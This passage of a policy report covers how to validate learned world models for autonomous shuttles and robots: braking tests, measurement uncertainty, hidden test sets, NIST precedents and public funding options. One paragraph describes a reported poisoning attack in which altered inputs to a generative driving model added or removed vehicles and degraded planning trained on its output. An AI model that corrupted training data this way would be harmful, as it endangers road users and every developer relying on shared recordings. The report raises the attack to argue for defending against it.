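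If the world model runs on board, the log should also contain its predictions. If the vendor used the model only for training or testing, investigators can run the archived version from the same starting state with the same commands and check whether it predicts the overrun. They need the exact version that produced the approval evidence, which is a practical reason for the EU requirement to store it.

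Complete sensor recordings would also capture everyone who uses the crossing in detail. The operator can keep the full recordings briefly and then save only incidents, hard braking and a random sample of ordinary trips. Without the random sample, the operator could not estimate how often the model is right.

The European Commission requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences without delay. These are collisions in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. Manufacturers have one month to report certain other problems, such as operation outside the approved conditions. They must also show each year that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval.

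An overrun of 1.5 m on an empty crossing injures nobody, so it is not a critical occurrence under this definition. It still refutes the Mill Street claim, which allows only 1 m. The contract should require a report of every breach of the claim, harmful or not, and require the vendor to pass each report on to the supplier of the world model.

The agency can detect many problems before the first breach by comparing each full stop with its prediction. Suppose that during approval the errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The average of 25 independent stops then has a standard error of 0.06 m. If the latest 25 stops end an average of 0.2 m beyond the predicted point, the difference is more than three standard errors. The agency then has good reason to inspect the brakes, tyres and road surface, even though nearly every stop is still within the limit.

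### Retesting after updates

The Mill Street claim lapses when anyone changes the model's weights, the tyres or the brakes. Other changes can matter just as much, but they do not all need the same test.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the world model | Repeat the paired stops, including some that the vendor has never seen |
| New driving policy | Repeat the closed-loop comparison, because the policy may reach situations where the model is inaccurate |
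| New camera or camera position | Test perception and predictions from the new viewpoint |
| New tyres or brakes | Measure stops again on dry and wet roads |
| New route, season or speed limit | Test the conditions that the old claim did not cover |

The agency can reuse a fixed set of stops to compare versions directly, but it should add new ones each time and retire those whose outcomes the vendor has seen. If monthly software updates leave the agency too little time for this testing, it can keep the approved version in service and accept new ones less often, with a faster procedure for urgent safety repairs.

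An improved world model can also give the operator reason to question an old approval. If the new version predicts that the shuttle will overrun the line in low sun, where the old version predicted a safe stop, the operator should recreate that situation on the track, even if nothing on the shuttle has changed. Until the test results are available, the shuttle should slow down or stay out of service when the sun is low.

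## Building shared tests and reference data

To check one shuttle at Mill Street, the agency has to measure friction, stage stops and keep the results secret from the vendor. A second city buying a different shuttle has to start again, and neither city can tell whether its measurements agree with the other's. Zhang and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, to develop shared evaluation methods, while sector agencies define the operating conditions. Such a programme would have to produce seven things:

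| Product | What it provides | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Paired real executions | Starting states, timed commands and outcomes, with many failures | A model that always predicts success can score well |
| Physical testbeds | Objects, floors and fixtures that other laboratories can build | Results may hold in only one room |
| Instruments | Forces, positions and friction, all recorded on one clock | Video leaves out causes such as weight and grip |
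| Hidden test sets | Recordings that developers never see | Models can memorise published answers |
| Checked automated judges | Both error rates, measured on known outcomes | A judge may accept failures |
| Uncertainty statements | A range around each reference value and score | Small differences may be noise |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | The same test in several laboratories | One laboratory may repeat its own error |

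Instruments need particular attention because most current tests rely on cameras. All four WorldOracle scores come from images, which don't show how hard a gripper squeezes or how much a carton weighs. At a forum of Chinese world-model companies covered in Huxiu's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026), one speaker said force and touch data were missing. Another said the industry has no agreed standard for which kinds of sensor data a model needs or how to align them.

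Poor alignment is easy to overlook. When Duan and colleagues delayed one of three camera views by half a second, long enough for a shuttle at 50 km/h to travel 7 m, their multi-camera score fell by only 2.9%.

### Four measurement terms applied to one grasp

Suppose a gripper holds a milk carton between two fingers, each pressing with force F. Friction can support the carton's weight if 2μF is at least mg, so the carton slips when the force falls below

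F = mg / (2μ)

A 1 kg carton with a friction coefficient of 0.3 slips when the grip force falls below 16.4 newtons (N). In the test, the gripper lifts the carton and slowly loosens its grip until the carton slips, while a sensor records the force. The tester then gives the world model the same starting image and commands, and notes the force at which the carton slips in the model's output. The measurement figures below are assumed.

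Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats the test with the same equipment over a short time. If ten slip forces measured this way have a standard deviation of 0.4 N, that figure describes the test's repeatability.

Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different laboratories, robots and operators. Suppose eight laboratories each test the carton ten times, and differences between them add a standard deviation of 1.2 N. A single result from an unspecified laboratory then has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 1.2²), or about 1.3 N, which is about three times the 0.4 N for repeated results from one laboratory.

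A measurement is traceable if a chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, connects it to a recognised standard. A laboratory whose force sensor reads 5% too high will report the same wrong slip force, 17.2 N, every time. It can find the error by hanging a calibrated 1 kg weight from the sensor, which will read 10.3 N instead of 9.8 N. An AI judge's verdict that "the carton slipped" has no chain of calibrations behind it, but testers can at least compare it with the force and position records.

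Measurement uncertainty states how far the true value could plausibly be from the result. One laboratory might list these sources:

| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Scatter, averaged over ten repetitions (0.4/√10) | 0.13 N |
| Calibration of the force sensor | 0.30 N |
| Differences between cartons | 0.50 N |

If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.6 N. Doubling it gives a range with about 95% confidence, so the laboratory reports 16.4 ± 1.2 N. A prediction of 15.6 N is consistent with that result, but a prediction of 12 N is wrong. The test cannot reliably show whether a model is within a permitted error of 1 N, and a thousand more repetitions would hardly help because they reduce only the uncertainty from the first source. Replacing the cartons with a standard dummy could reduce the uncertainty from the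 third source to 0.1 N and the range to about ± 0.7 N, but the dummy may behave less like a real carton.

An interlaboratory comparison tests these uncertainty statements. If every laboratory claims an uncertainty of 0.6 N but their averages have a standard deviation of 1.2 N, at least some have probably missed a source of error. The programme could first send one dummy carton to all eight laboratories, which would reveal differences in sensors, robots and procedure. Each laboratory could then build its own dummy from the same drawings. Any additional spread in the results would show that the drawings are not specific enough.

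WorldOracle's published ranges show how much the scores depend on the choice of episodes. Duan and colleagues calculated them from 5,000 random resamples of their episodes, so the ranges don't include the variation that another laboratory, another robot of the same type or another AI judge would add.

### How much reference data would be enough

WorldOracle's 275 human-operated episodes last about two minutes each, which makes 550 minutes, or roughly nine hours. To compare this with what a safety claim needs, assume a programme covering four tasks, three robots and five conditions, such as different lighting and surfaces. That gives 60 combinations. Assume also that an attempt takes two minutes including the reset, that attempts are independent, and that the model predicts every outcome correctly. By the rule of three, 95% confidence then requires:

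| Highest rate of wrong predictions in each combination | Attempts per combination | Total attempts | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,800 | 60 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 18,000 | 600 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 180,000 | 6,000 hours |

The tests in the 1% row would take about 65 times as many hours as WorldOracle's 275 episodes provide. Ten robots working 40 hours a week could complete the tests in the last row in 15 weeks. Spreading 300 attempts over all 60 combinations would give each one five, and five correct predictions out of five are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% in that combination.

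To show that a model misses at most 5% of failures, the programme needs 60 real failures per combination, and the model must predict all of them correctly. If 40% of attempts fail, as in WorldOracle's human-operated episodes, collecting them takes 150 attempts per combination and 300 hours in total. A policy that fails 1% of the time would need 6,000 attempts per combination to produce as many failures. The programme would therefore have to cause most failures deliberately, for instance with weak grips, and report them separately from failures in normal operation.

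Once these attempts are recorded, researchers can use them to test any number of models in open loop. A closed-loop comparison with a new policy needs new real runs, so the testbeds have to stay open after the first dataset is complete.

### NIST's face recognition evaluations

NIST has long tested software on data that developers cannot see. Developers anywhere could enter its 2024 face-in-video evaluation for free (*FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024). They connected their software to a published interface, ran NIST's validation package, and submitted the encrypted result. NIST's Patrick Grother told AFCEA that running compiled software on hidden images at large scale provides "repeatability and fairness and statistical robustness".

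NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2018) ruled out anonymous entries and required full attribution for a 2018 evaluation, so developers could not hide a poor result behind a pseudonym. Since 2017, developers have been able to submit software continuously rather than wait for occasional rounds, although NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) limits each developer to one submission every four months in the main tracks.

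The published scores separate two errors. A false match treats two people as one, while a false non-match fails to recognise the same person in two photos. Setting the software's match threshold to reduce one error increases the other, so NIST fixes the false match rate and compares the false non-match rates. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports an example in which the software missed 1.08% of same-person pairs at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons of different people.

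World-model tests could use the same method. An evaluator could set each model's threshold so that it wrongly rejects 5% of successful actions, then compare how many failing actions each model accepts. This would prevent a model from scoring well by predicting failure for every action. NIST also publishes uncertainty ranges with its iris-recognition results. In one 2026 result, the software missed 0.51% of searches for enrolled people, plus or minus 0.07 percentage points at 90% confidence.

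Several conditions made the face evaluations work. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so every algorithm can be scored against the same answer key. Government agencies already held large photo collections, and a 2019 NIST study of demographic differences tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images. Companies also want good results to advertise. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, announced a top result in August. In a related competition, NIST required companies to state that its results were not an endorsement.

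Hidden recordings, fixed interfaces and attributed results would suit a world-model evaluation. In closed-loop tests, however, no single recording can serve as an answer key, because the actions differ from model to model. NIST's approach to face software is also difficult to apply because manufacturers adapt world models to their own robots. NIST does not train the face software submitted to it, since customers almost always use it as delivered. A laboratory evaluating world models could test each adapted version or supply standard training data to everyone. WorldOracle supplies 1,779 one-minute episodes for one of its robots, about 30 hours in all.

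The face programme also has problems that a new programme could repeat. NIST is preparing a report on the gap between the prototypes it tests and the products in use, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. In 2025, an upgrade halted its face and iris tests for just over a month, as Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reports. A second laboratory able to run the same tests would reduce dependence on NIST.

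Data collection needs its own rules. Researchers criticised NIST for using mugshots taken before trial and photos of dead people, and for a dataset in which 47.5% of the photos showed Black people, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. Recordings of real streets would raise similar questions about consent and who appears in the data.

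### Standard tests for emergency-response robots

In 2005, NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security began developing tests for robots that search collapsed buildings or handle bombs. The standards organisation ASTM International adopted the tests through a committee of robot developers, emergency responders and test administrators. In 2016, ASTM had 15 of these standards and announced that it was doubling the suite (Occupational Health & Safety, *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods*, 2016). The suite now contains more than 50 test methods.

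NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes each test method by its apparatus, procedure, metric and definition of a fault. The apparatuses are cheap and easy to copy. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* explains that many are made of a common type of wooden board, which gives every laboratory a surface with similar friction. Their shapes are abstract so that results are repeatable within one facility and reproducible across others.

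The guide describes how a buyer's need became a test. A sponsor wanted small robots that soldiers or responders could throw into place, so NIST built a 2.4 m wall. After each throw, the robot had to drive to a circle, identify hazard labels and relay spoken numbers. Developers were reluctant to throw their robots at first, then looked for ways to soften the impact. Some changed the wheels, sprockets or materials, and one kept the robot's heading and orientation steady in flight. Responders validated other tests in exercises, and robot competitions helped NIST refine the apparatus.

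Under a simple statistical rule in NIST (2021), testers accept with 80% confidence that a robot is 80% reliable after 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. A robot that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of completing ten repetitions without a fault. If testers check the rule at all three points, its total chance of passing is 19.5%, just below the 20% that 80% confidence permits. Testers can therefore continue after a fault without overstating their confidence.

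Buyers used the ground-robot test methods to specify more than $60 million worth of robots, and over 250 bomb technicians used them for training. The methods succeeded partly because they gave developers and buyers a common physical task. Buyers could also choose the 20 or 30 tests that matched their missions instead of relying on one total score.

A programme for world models could use the same apparatus to record comparable real-world runs, but the pass mark is far too low for a shuttle. A robot that is 80% reliable fails one attempt in five, which may be tolerable when a remote operator can try again, but not when a vehicle approaches a pedestrian. The developer also chooses an expert operator to show the robot's best performance. Tao Dacheng, who chaired the forum reported by Huxiu, observed that deployment depends on how bad the worst attempt is, while a demonstration measures only the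 best one.

NIST encourages teams to rehearse its robot tests, because a robot that gets better at climbing the test stairs has gained a physical skill. A world model trained on recordings of those stairs, however, may only have memorised what happens there. Laboratories can publish the apparatus and procedure, but they should hide the particular runs, loads and commands used for scoring.

### Open data and hidden tests

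Open data let small developers compete and outsiders find mistakes. Rädsch and colleagues found the unclear prompts in Physics-IQ because they had access to the benchmark. Duan and colleagues released WorldOracle's datasets and evaluation code, so others can check its labels, but future developers can also train on its answers. Keeping test data hidden prevents such training but can conceal poor labels.

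A programme could divide its recordings into an open practice set, a hidden test set and a sealed reserve. It should divide them by session, object and laboratory rather than by individual attempt. A second laboratory should audit the hidden labels before scoring begins.

Developers can learn about a hidden test from their scores even if the recordings never leak. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions that all predict 90% of outcomes correctly, and the test has 400 independent recordings. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average. NIST's limit of one submission every four months allows three a year, which would reduce this to about 1.3 points. The laboratory can reduce it further by rounding the scores it reports and using part of the reserve to confirm any result that supports an approval.

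### General tests and sector tests

A general test reaches more developers and spreads the cost of building it, but a high average score may say little about how well a model performs in a particular use. In November 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published an evaluation with 158 indicators, on which the best of 16 world models scored 53.32, according to TMTPost's *世界模型变天了*. The article says there is still no accepted pass mark for physical accuracy. Earlier that month, the technology company Baidu proposed five criteria of its own, and the only evidence that its model meets them comes from Baidu.

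Sector tests can have pass marks because they concern a known use, but separate programmes for vehicles, hospitals and warehouses could duplicate work and produce scores that cannot be compared. Zhang and colleagues propose a division of work that would avoid some of this. A common method would specify how to synchronise sensors, calculate uncertainty, check judges and format commands. The transport authority would decide how to test with wet roads and pedestrians and what stopping errors to permit, while a warehouse regulator would choose the loads and aisle widths.

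NIST's face recognition evaluations already use a common procedure across separate conditions. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) lists six categories of image, including visa photos, mugshots and webcam images. World-model results should likewise be reported separately for each condition, such as dry and wet roads.

### When to retire a test

Developers gradually fit their models to any influential test. To detect this, the laboratory can compare scores on the old hidden set with scores on fresh recordings from the reserve. Lower scores on the fresh recordings could also mean that those recordings are harder, so the laboratory should also run an archived model frozen before the old test began.

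Suppose both sets contain 1,000 independent recordings:

| Model | Old set | Fresh set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived model | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| New model | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The archived model's result suggests that four points of the new model's fall came from the new test being harder. The other six points are about 2.6 times their standard error, which is good evidence that the developer fitted the new model to the old test set. The laboratory should then stop using the old set for approvals and publish it, so that outsiders can audit past results and developers can train on it. Running both tests side by side for one round would let buyers compare earlier scores with later ones.

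Changing the conditions can also keep a test useful. NIST introduced new datasets for its 2012 face evaluation and, as accuracy improved, planned to extend the maximum time between two photos of the same person to 20 years. For the grasping test, a laboratory could add heavier cartons and slipperier surfaces. It should decide the range of difficulty with users, because a harder test is pointless if the new conditions never occur in use.

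A saturated test can still be worth keeping. Even if every current model correctly predicts that a weak grip will drop the carton, the test may detect an error in a future update. The laboratory can keep the test as a minimum requirement and leave it out of the ranking, as long as the recordings remain secret and the condition still matters.

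## Paying for and organising public measurement

Every city that buys a shuttle would benefit from shared recordings and testbeds, but no city has much reason to pay for them. Suppose a shared programme of braking tests costs $12 million a year and saves each city that buys a shuttle $600,000 on its own tests. If 40 cities buy shuttles each year, together they save $24 million, twice the cost of the programme. But no city will spend $12 million to save $600,000, and each does best by using results that others have paid for.

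Economists call a product a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Published test methods and open recordings fit this description. A hidden test set fits it less well, because a laboratory can charge for each submission, as private certification firms do. The case for public money is therefore strongest for methods, reference data and comparisons between laboratories, and weaker for routine tests of a finished product, which the vendor can pay for.

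### Why companies supply too few tests

Video is abundant, but a recording that pairs each command with its result requires somebody to operate a machine. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies with large fleets collect such data as they operate, so each deployment adds to their lead. They expect the market to supply too little shared data, especially for uses such as disaster response, where many small buyers each need a little. Companies also have the most reason to withhold records of failures, which assessors need most, because a log of near misses helps competitors and gives an injured person's lawyer evidence.

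A company that judges its own product also has a conflict of interest, and hiring an outside auditor does not necessarily remove it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and had their work checked with repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. For world models, it suggests that the agency should choose the laboratory even if the vendor pays.

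Companies release datasets and benchmarks, and their own products often do well on them, as with GigaWorld-1 and Baidu's criteria. Outsiders can still learn from these tests, particularly if they can inspect the recordings. But the company decides which weaknesses to test and when to stop maintaining the benchmark.

### What the Stanford brief proposes

Zhang and colleagues assign work to NIST and the sector agencies, and they also want a shared pool of robot recordings and simulation environments. The pool would belong to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that gives researchers access to computing and data. In Stanford HAI's interview, co-author Russell Wald says the departments of Transportation, Energy, and Health and Human Services could provide testbeds.

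Procurement would give vendors a reason to take part. Co-author Amy Zegart wants every government purchase of such systems to require independent testing, access to the simulation environment and real-world validation. The brief adds that governments should fund the development of tests as research instead of expecting it on demand, because a small city can't develop a new measurement method between issuing a tender and signing a contract.

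The brief gives no costs for any of this. The $12 million in the example would cover 25 staff at $250,000 each, 5,000 hours on a test track at $1,000 an hour, and $750,000 for robots and instruments. These prices are assumptions, but they show the scale of a modest programme for one kind of vehicle.

HAI receives funding from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li has a post at World Labs, though HAI states that no outside entity determines its research agenda or findings. These ties matter more for the proposed public pool of robot data than for the proposed independent tests, because the tests could embarrass all three companies, while the pool could help a start-up such as World Labs compete with firms that own fleets. That doesn't make the pool a bad idea, but people without a stake in it should decide what it contains and who may use it.

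A public pool of recordings also needs protection against tampering. Tran describes an attack published in February 2026, in which researchers altered the spatial inputs to a generative driving model so that it added or removed vehicles. The resulting videos looked normal, but training on them worsened planning performance by roughly 20%. A corrupted recording could affect every developer who trains on it, so part of the budget has to pay for checking where recordings came from.

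### How the Institute for Security and Technology differs

Tran's primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, appeared in the same month as the Stanford brief. Its questions for policymakers include who has the authority to certify systems that rely on world models, but it proposes no funding programme. Tran notes that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires tests under adversarial conditions, but does not cover whether the simulated world in which a system trained is trustworthy. NIST wrote its profile of generative-AI risks mainly with language models in mind.

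The two publications also differ on how much to rely on testing before deployment. Zhang and colleagues want to develop the missing tests and require field trials in the meantime. Tran considers the possibility that some flaws will appear only once a machine acts, especially in models that predict an internal state instead of images. Regulators might then rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability, or on separate software that can stop the machine.

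This is more a reason to broaden the measurement programme than to abandon it. A model without images can still predict where a shuttle will stop, and an assessor can compare that prediction with where it actually stops. To decide on a recall, a regulator also needs to know whether late stops are more common than it expected from the approval evidence. Public money should therefore pay for measurements in service as well as before approval.

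### What the TREC study can and cannot show

The best-known estimate of the returns on a public AI evaluation concerns text search. In 1992, NIST and the US defence research agency DARPA started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Participants searched the same collection of documents for the same topics and submitted ranked results. NIST pooled the top results from all the systems, and human assessors judged which of these documents were relevant. Researchers could reuse the documents, topics and judgements to test later systems.

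NIST commissioned the research institute RTI International to study the economic effects of its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, used interviews and a survey to estimate what the programme was worth to researchers, compared with its never having existed. They estimated that each dollar spent by NIST and its partners had returned between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits.

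The study also attributed to TREC about a third of the more than 200% improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. This figure is more impressive than the return per dollar but less certain, because nobody can observe how search engines would have developed without TREC. The return per dollar depends on a similar comparison, and on answers from people who had benefited from the programme and may have wanted it to continue. NIST also paid for the study, though this doesn't mean the calculations are wrong.

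A more basic problem with using the study as an analogy for world models is that robot tests are harder to reuse than document collections. A collection is cheap to copy, and a new search engine can run on it years later, but closed-loop tests of robots need new physical runs for each new policy. Running costs would therefore be higher, and fewer researchers would benefit from each dollar.

The benefits would differ too, because Rowe and colleagues valued savings in research, whereas a test for shuttles is mainly supposed to prevent injuries. A test could do that by keeping an unsafe shuttle off the road, even if it saved researchers nothing. It could also cause harm by leading a buyer to trust a poor model. TREC is evidence that a public body can run a shared test for many years and that researchers will use it, but multiplying a robotics budget by 3.35 would not give a useful estimate of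 a shuttle test's benefits.

### American programmes and budgets

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for fiscal year 2026, about 60% more than the year before. Most of the increase was unrelated to NIST's measurements. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that $663.2 million of the total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, including construction outside NIST. Funding for NIST's laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

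Congress directed at least $55 million of the 2026 budget to AI research and measurement science, according to Federal Budget IQ. Up to $10 million of that was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced commercial AI. Gates and Szakal put CAISI's current funding at $11.0 million. The White House asked for $28.0 million for 2027, with priorities that include cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and advanced Chinese models, but not world models.

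The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding to $729.2 million, and the House draft would cut it to $725.4 million. Both were still proposals as of June 2026. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* notes that Congress largely preserved research funding in 2026 after the White House proposed large cuts. The $12 million programme would cost more than CAISI's current budget but equal only 1.4% of NIST's laboratory funding.

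NIST's robotics programme is much closer to what a shuttle buyer needs. Saidi (2026) writes in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* that regulators have no independent way to evaluate a vehicle's driving decisions before deployment. With the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, NIST collected data in 80 driving scenarios on a test road. It has also measured how its own test vehicle brakes from various speeds, and is developing methods to judge whether the software made the best available choice.

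That work continues in simulation, using scenarios from federal crash data and another scenario database. NIST's *Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* promises regulators a tool that does not depend on what manufacturers disclose. Such a tool would address the problem of vendors judging their own vehicles, but the programme evaluates driving decisions, not the accuracy of learned simulators. It could be extended by comparing a vendor's world model with the braking runs NIST has already recorded.

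Other recent programmes have less to do with validation. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests models on hidden data, but its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists the NIST AI Consortium's six task groups, which cover subjects including documentation and evaluation methods. None is devoted to robots or world models.

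In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres run by the non-profit MITRE, according to Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*. Their names mention manufacturing and critical infrastructure. The projects NIST described in August 2026 aim to increase drone production tenfold in two years and detect cyberattacks faster, not to test robots.

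NAIRR, which gives researchers access to computing time, data and models, began as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version. In 2025, the NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for an organisation to take on the narrower task of running its operations. Zhang and colleagues want robot recordings to become an explicit target because a general research resource may not collect them.

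Congress is also considering a robotics commission. Under the U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), introduced on 4 June, 18 members would study competitiveness, supply chains, investment and the workforce. The bill specifies no funding amount and does not list testing as a subject, although the commission could add it. The U.S. House's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), which dates from February, sets a shorter limit of 18 months for the final report, as does a version proposed in June as an amendment to a defence bill. The president of the robotics industry association A3 told The Robot Report that a commission could be the first major step towards a national strategy.

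### Programmes in Europe, Britain and China

In 2023, the EU and its member states launched four testing and experimentation facilities with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. They cover manufacturing, health, farming and food, and cities. Companies can test AI products and robots there in realistic settings before selling them. The facilities could provide the physical half of a paired test. However, they are meant to help products reach the market, and companies that want help with development may not want their failures published.

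The UK's National Physical Laboratory maintains the country's measurement standards. It has worked with the Met Office, the national weather service, on how rain and fog affect the sensors of automated vehicles. This work is useful for Mill Street because it connects a camera's performance to measured weather, but it does not establish whether a generated wet road has the correct friction.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's research funding agency ARIA, uses "world model" in a different sense in its plans, to mean an explicit mathematical description that experts can inspect. An AI system proposes a plan, and software tries to prove that, within that description, the plan keeps the risk below a limit. Such a proof would be stronger than any number of test drives if the description is right. If the description contains a friction coefficient of 0.5 but the road provides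 only 0.4, the shuttle will stop too late even if the proof is flawless.

China is spending on robot data as well as on models. A state-backed centre in Shanghai opened a training site in January 2025 where more than 100 robots could record demonstrations. In late 2025, the industry ministry formed a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. Tran reports that researchers at a Chinese conference that year named building world models as a priority in the field's first systematic roadmap. The robot data centres mainly serve developers who want to train robots, but their recordings would also support validation if the centres kept some recordings secret and included enough failures.

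| Programme | Money and date | Nearest work to validating world models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories | $843.9 million, fiscal 2026 | Robot tests and automated-vehicle decisions |
| CAISI | $11.0 million in 2026, $28.0 million requested for 2027 | Tests of advanced commercial AI, mainly for security risks |
| MITRE centres | $20 million, announced December 2025 | AI for drone production, not its validation |
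| NAIRR | Up to $35 million offered in 2025 for operations | Shared computing, data and models |
| US robotics commission | No sum in the Senate bill | Policy advice |
| EU test facilities | Over €220 million from 2023 | Physical sites for testing AI products |
| National Physical Laboratory | Part of the UK's spending on measurement | Sensor tests in bad weather |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Proofs based on explicit models |
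| Chinese data and standards centres | Various state and city funds | Robot recordings and standards |

None of these programmes lists the validation of learned world models as a separate funded task, but several have parts that a validation programme would need. The cheapest way to start would be to add learned simulators to NIST's vehicle and robot work, because NIST already has the test vehicle, the apparatus and the people.

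### Objections to a public programme

Standards written too early can fix the wrong design in place. A rule requiring every world model to generate video, for example, would exclude models that predict only positions or internal states. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider a rigid set of rules premature. A public laboratory can avoid most of this problem by first standardising measurements, such as the distance a shuttle needs to stop on a wet road, which does not depend on the design of the model that predicts it.

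Organisations would similarly use NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But if every city designs its own braking test, a good result in one city is of little use to others, so the tests still need a common method while each sector sets its own conditions.

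Large companies could also take over the programme. They can afford to send engineers to every meeting, and those engineers often know the technology best. At NIST's *AI for Manufacturing Workshop* (2026), the Nvidia vice-president who leads the company's safety initiative for robots and vehicles was a plenary speaker on safety. In China, founders of the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot became vice-chairs of the new standards committee. Neither case proves that companies have taken control, but a committee of manufacturers is unlikely to choose a test that its members' products fail.

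Public funding alone does not prevent this. NIST could let companies comment on methods while its own staff choose the hidden recordings, and it could pay the travel and testing costs of small firms and user groups. Published minutes would show who asked to drop a condition. If a laboratory charges vendors, the Gujarat experiment suggests collecting the fees in a common fund and assigning the assessors independently.

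The slow timetable is a more serious difficulty. If the Senate bill became law at the end of 2026, the commission's final report would be due around January 2029, and Congress would start considering its advice only then. By comparison, the best published score on the original Physics-IQ test more than doubled in less than 18 months. Wald also says that many US lawmakers don't know what a world model is, according to The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*.

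A measurement laboratory can start work without waiting for a commission. NIST released the plan for its new hidden-data evaluation in July 2026 and scheduled the first tests for August. Physical tests take longer to prepare than image tasks, but NIST can reuse existing ones. Most tasks in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, proposed in April, come from tests it had already standardised. A slow agency can be useful if it measures something that changes slowly, such as braking, but it will struggle to keep up if it tries to rank every new model.

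Even a fast, independent laboratory could give false assurance. A vendor could advertise a good result on dry roads, and a buyer could treat it as approval for all weather. Disclaimers would do little for buyers who don't read them. The laboratory should publish the errors for each condition, with the exact model version and an expiry date, and issue no general certificate. Sector agencies should also keep their own requirements for field tests. Even then, some buyers will misuse the results.

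Finally, the money might be better spent on track testing. A series of 300 full stops takes 50 hours, which costs $50,000 at $1,000 an hour. The $12 million would pay for 240 such series, enough for each of the 40 cities to test its own shuttle in six conditions without a simulator. A shared programme that saves $600,000 per purchase needs at least 20 purchases a year to cover its cost, so track testing is the better use of the money if there are only a handful of buyers.

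The choice is less stark in practice because field tests produce good reference data. If the city records the commands, friction, speeds and stopping points from its 300 stops, it can also use the data to help test the next vendor's model. The extra cost is for instruments, data handling and secrecy. A new programme should therefore first pay for field tests that agencies need anyway, and add simulations and rankings only if buyers use the recordings.

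### Grants, a standing laboratory, prizes and procurement

Grants suit problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as measuring how often an AI judge accepts a failed grasp. Several university teams can try different methods, and the government can stop funding those that don't work. But a grant usually ends after a few years, and researchers advance their careers by publishing something new, so few will spend a decade calibrating the same force sensor or keeping an old test set secret.

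A standing laboratory can do that routine work. It can keep archived models, repeat old tests, notice when a developer has fitted a model to the test questions, and retain staff who know why a test failed last time. But it needs money every year, and the proposed cuts at NIST show how uncertain that funding can be. A budget for several years and a second laboratory holding the same recordings would reduce the risk.

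Prizes attract teams that would never apply for a government grant, and the sponsor pays only for success. DARPA's Robotics Challenge brought humanoid robots together on tasks that NIST had designed. But NIST says nobody has rigorously compared such robots since, and it proposed a replacement more than a decade later. A sponsor also needs a trustworthy test before it can award a prize. A prize would suit a narrow, measurable problem, such as building a cheap sensor that estimates road friction to within 4%, better than it would suit maintaining a national test set.

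Once the tests exist, buyers can require vendors to use them. Saidi says that NIST's work on emergency-response robots has informed purchases worth more than $300 million. A 4% charge on purchases of that size would raise the $12 million for one year, although the purchases took place over many years. Vendors would probably pass the charge on to buyers. A national fund would be fairer to small cities, which need the same wet-road test as large ones but buy fewer shuttles.

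| Instrument | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Inventing and comparing new methods | Maintenance stops when the money ends |
| Standing laboratory | Hidden tests, calibration and repeated measurements | Depends on annual budgets |
| Prizes | A narrow problem with a measurable solution | Comparisons may end with the contest |
| Procurement | Making vendors submit to tests | Buyers can't require tests that don't exist |

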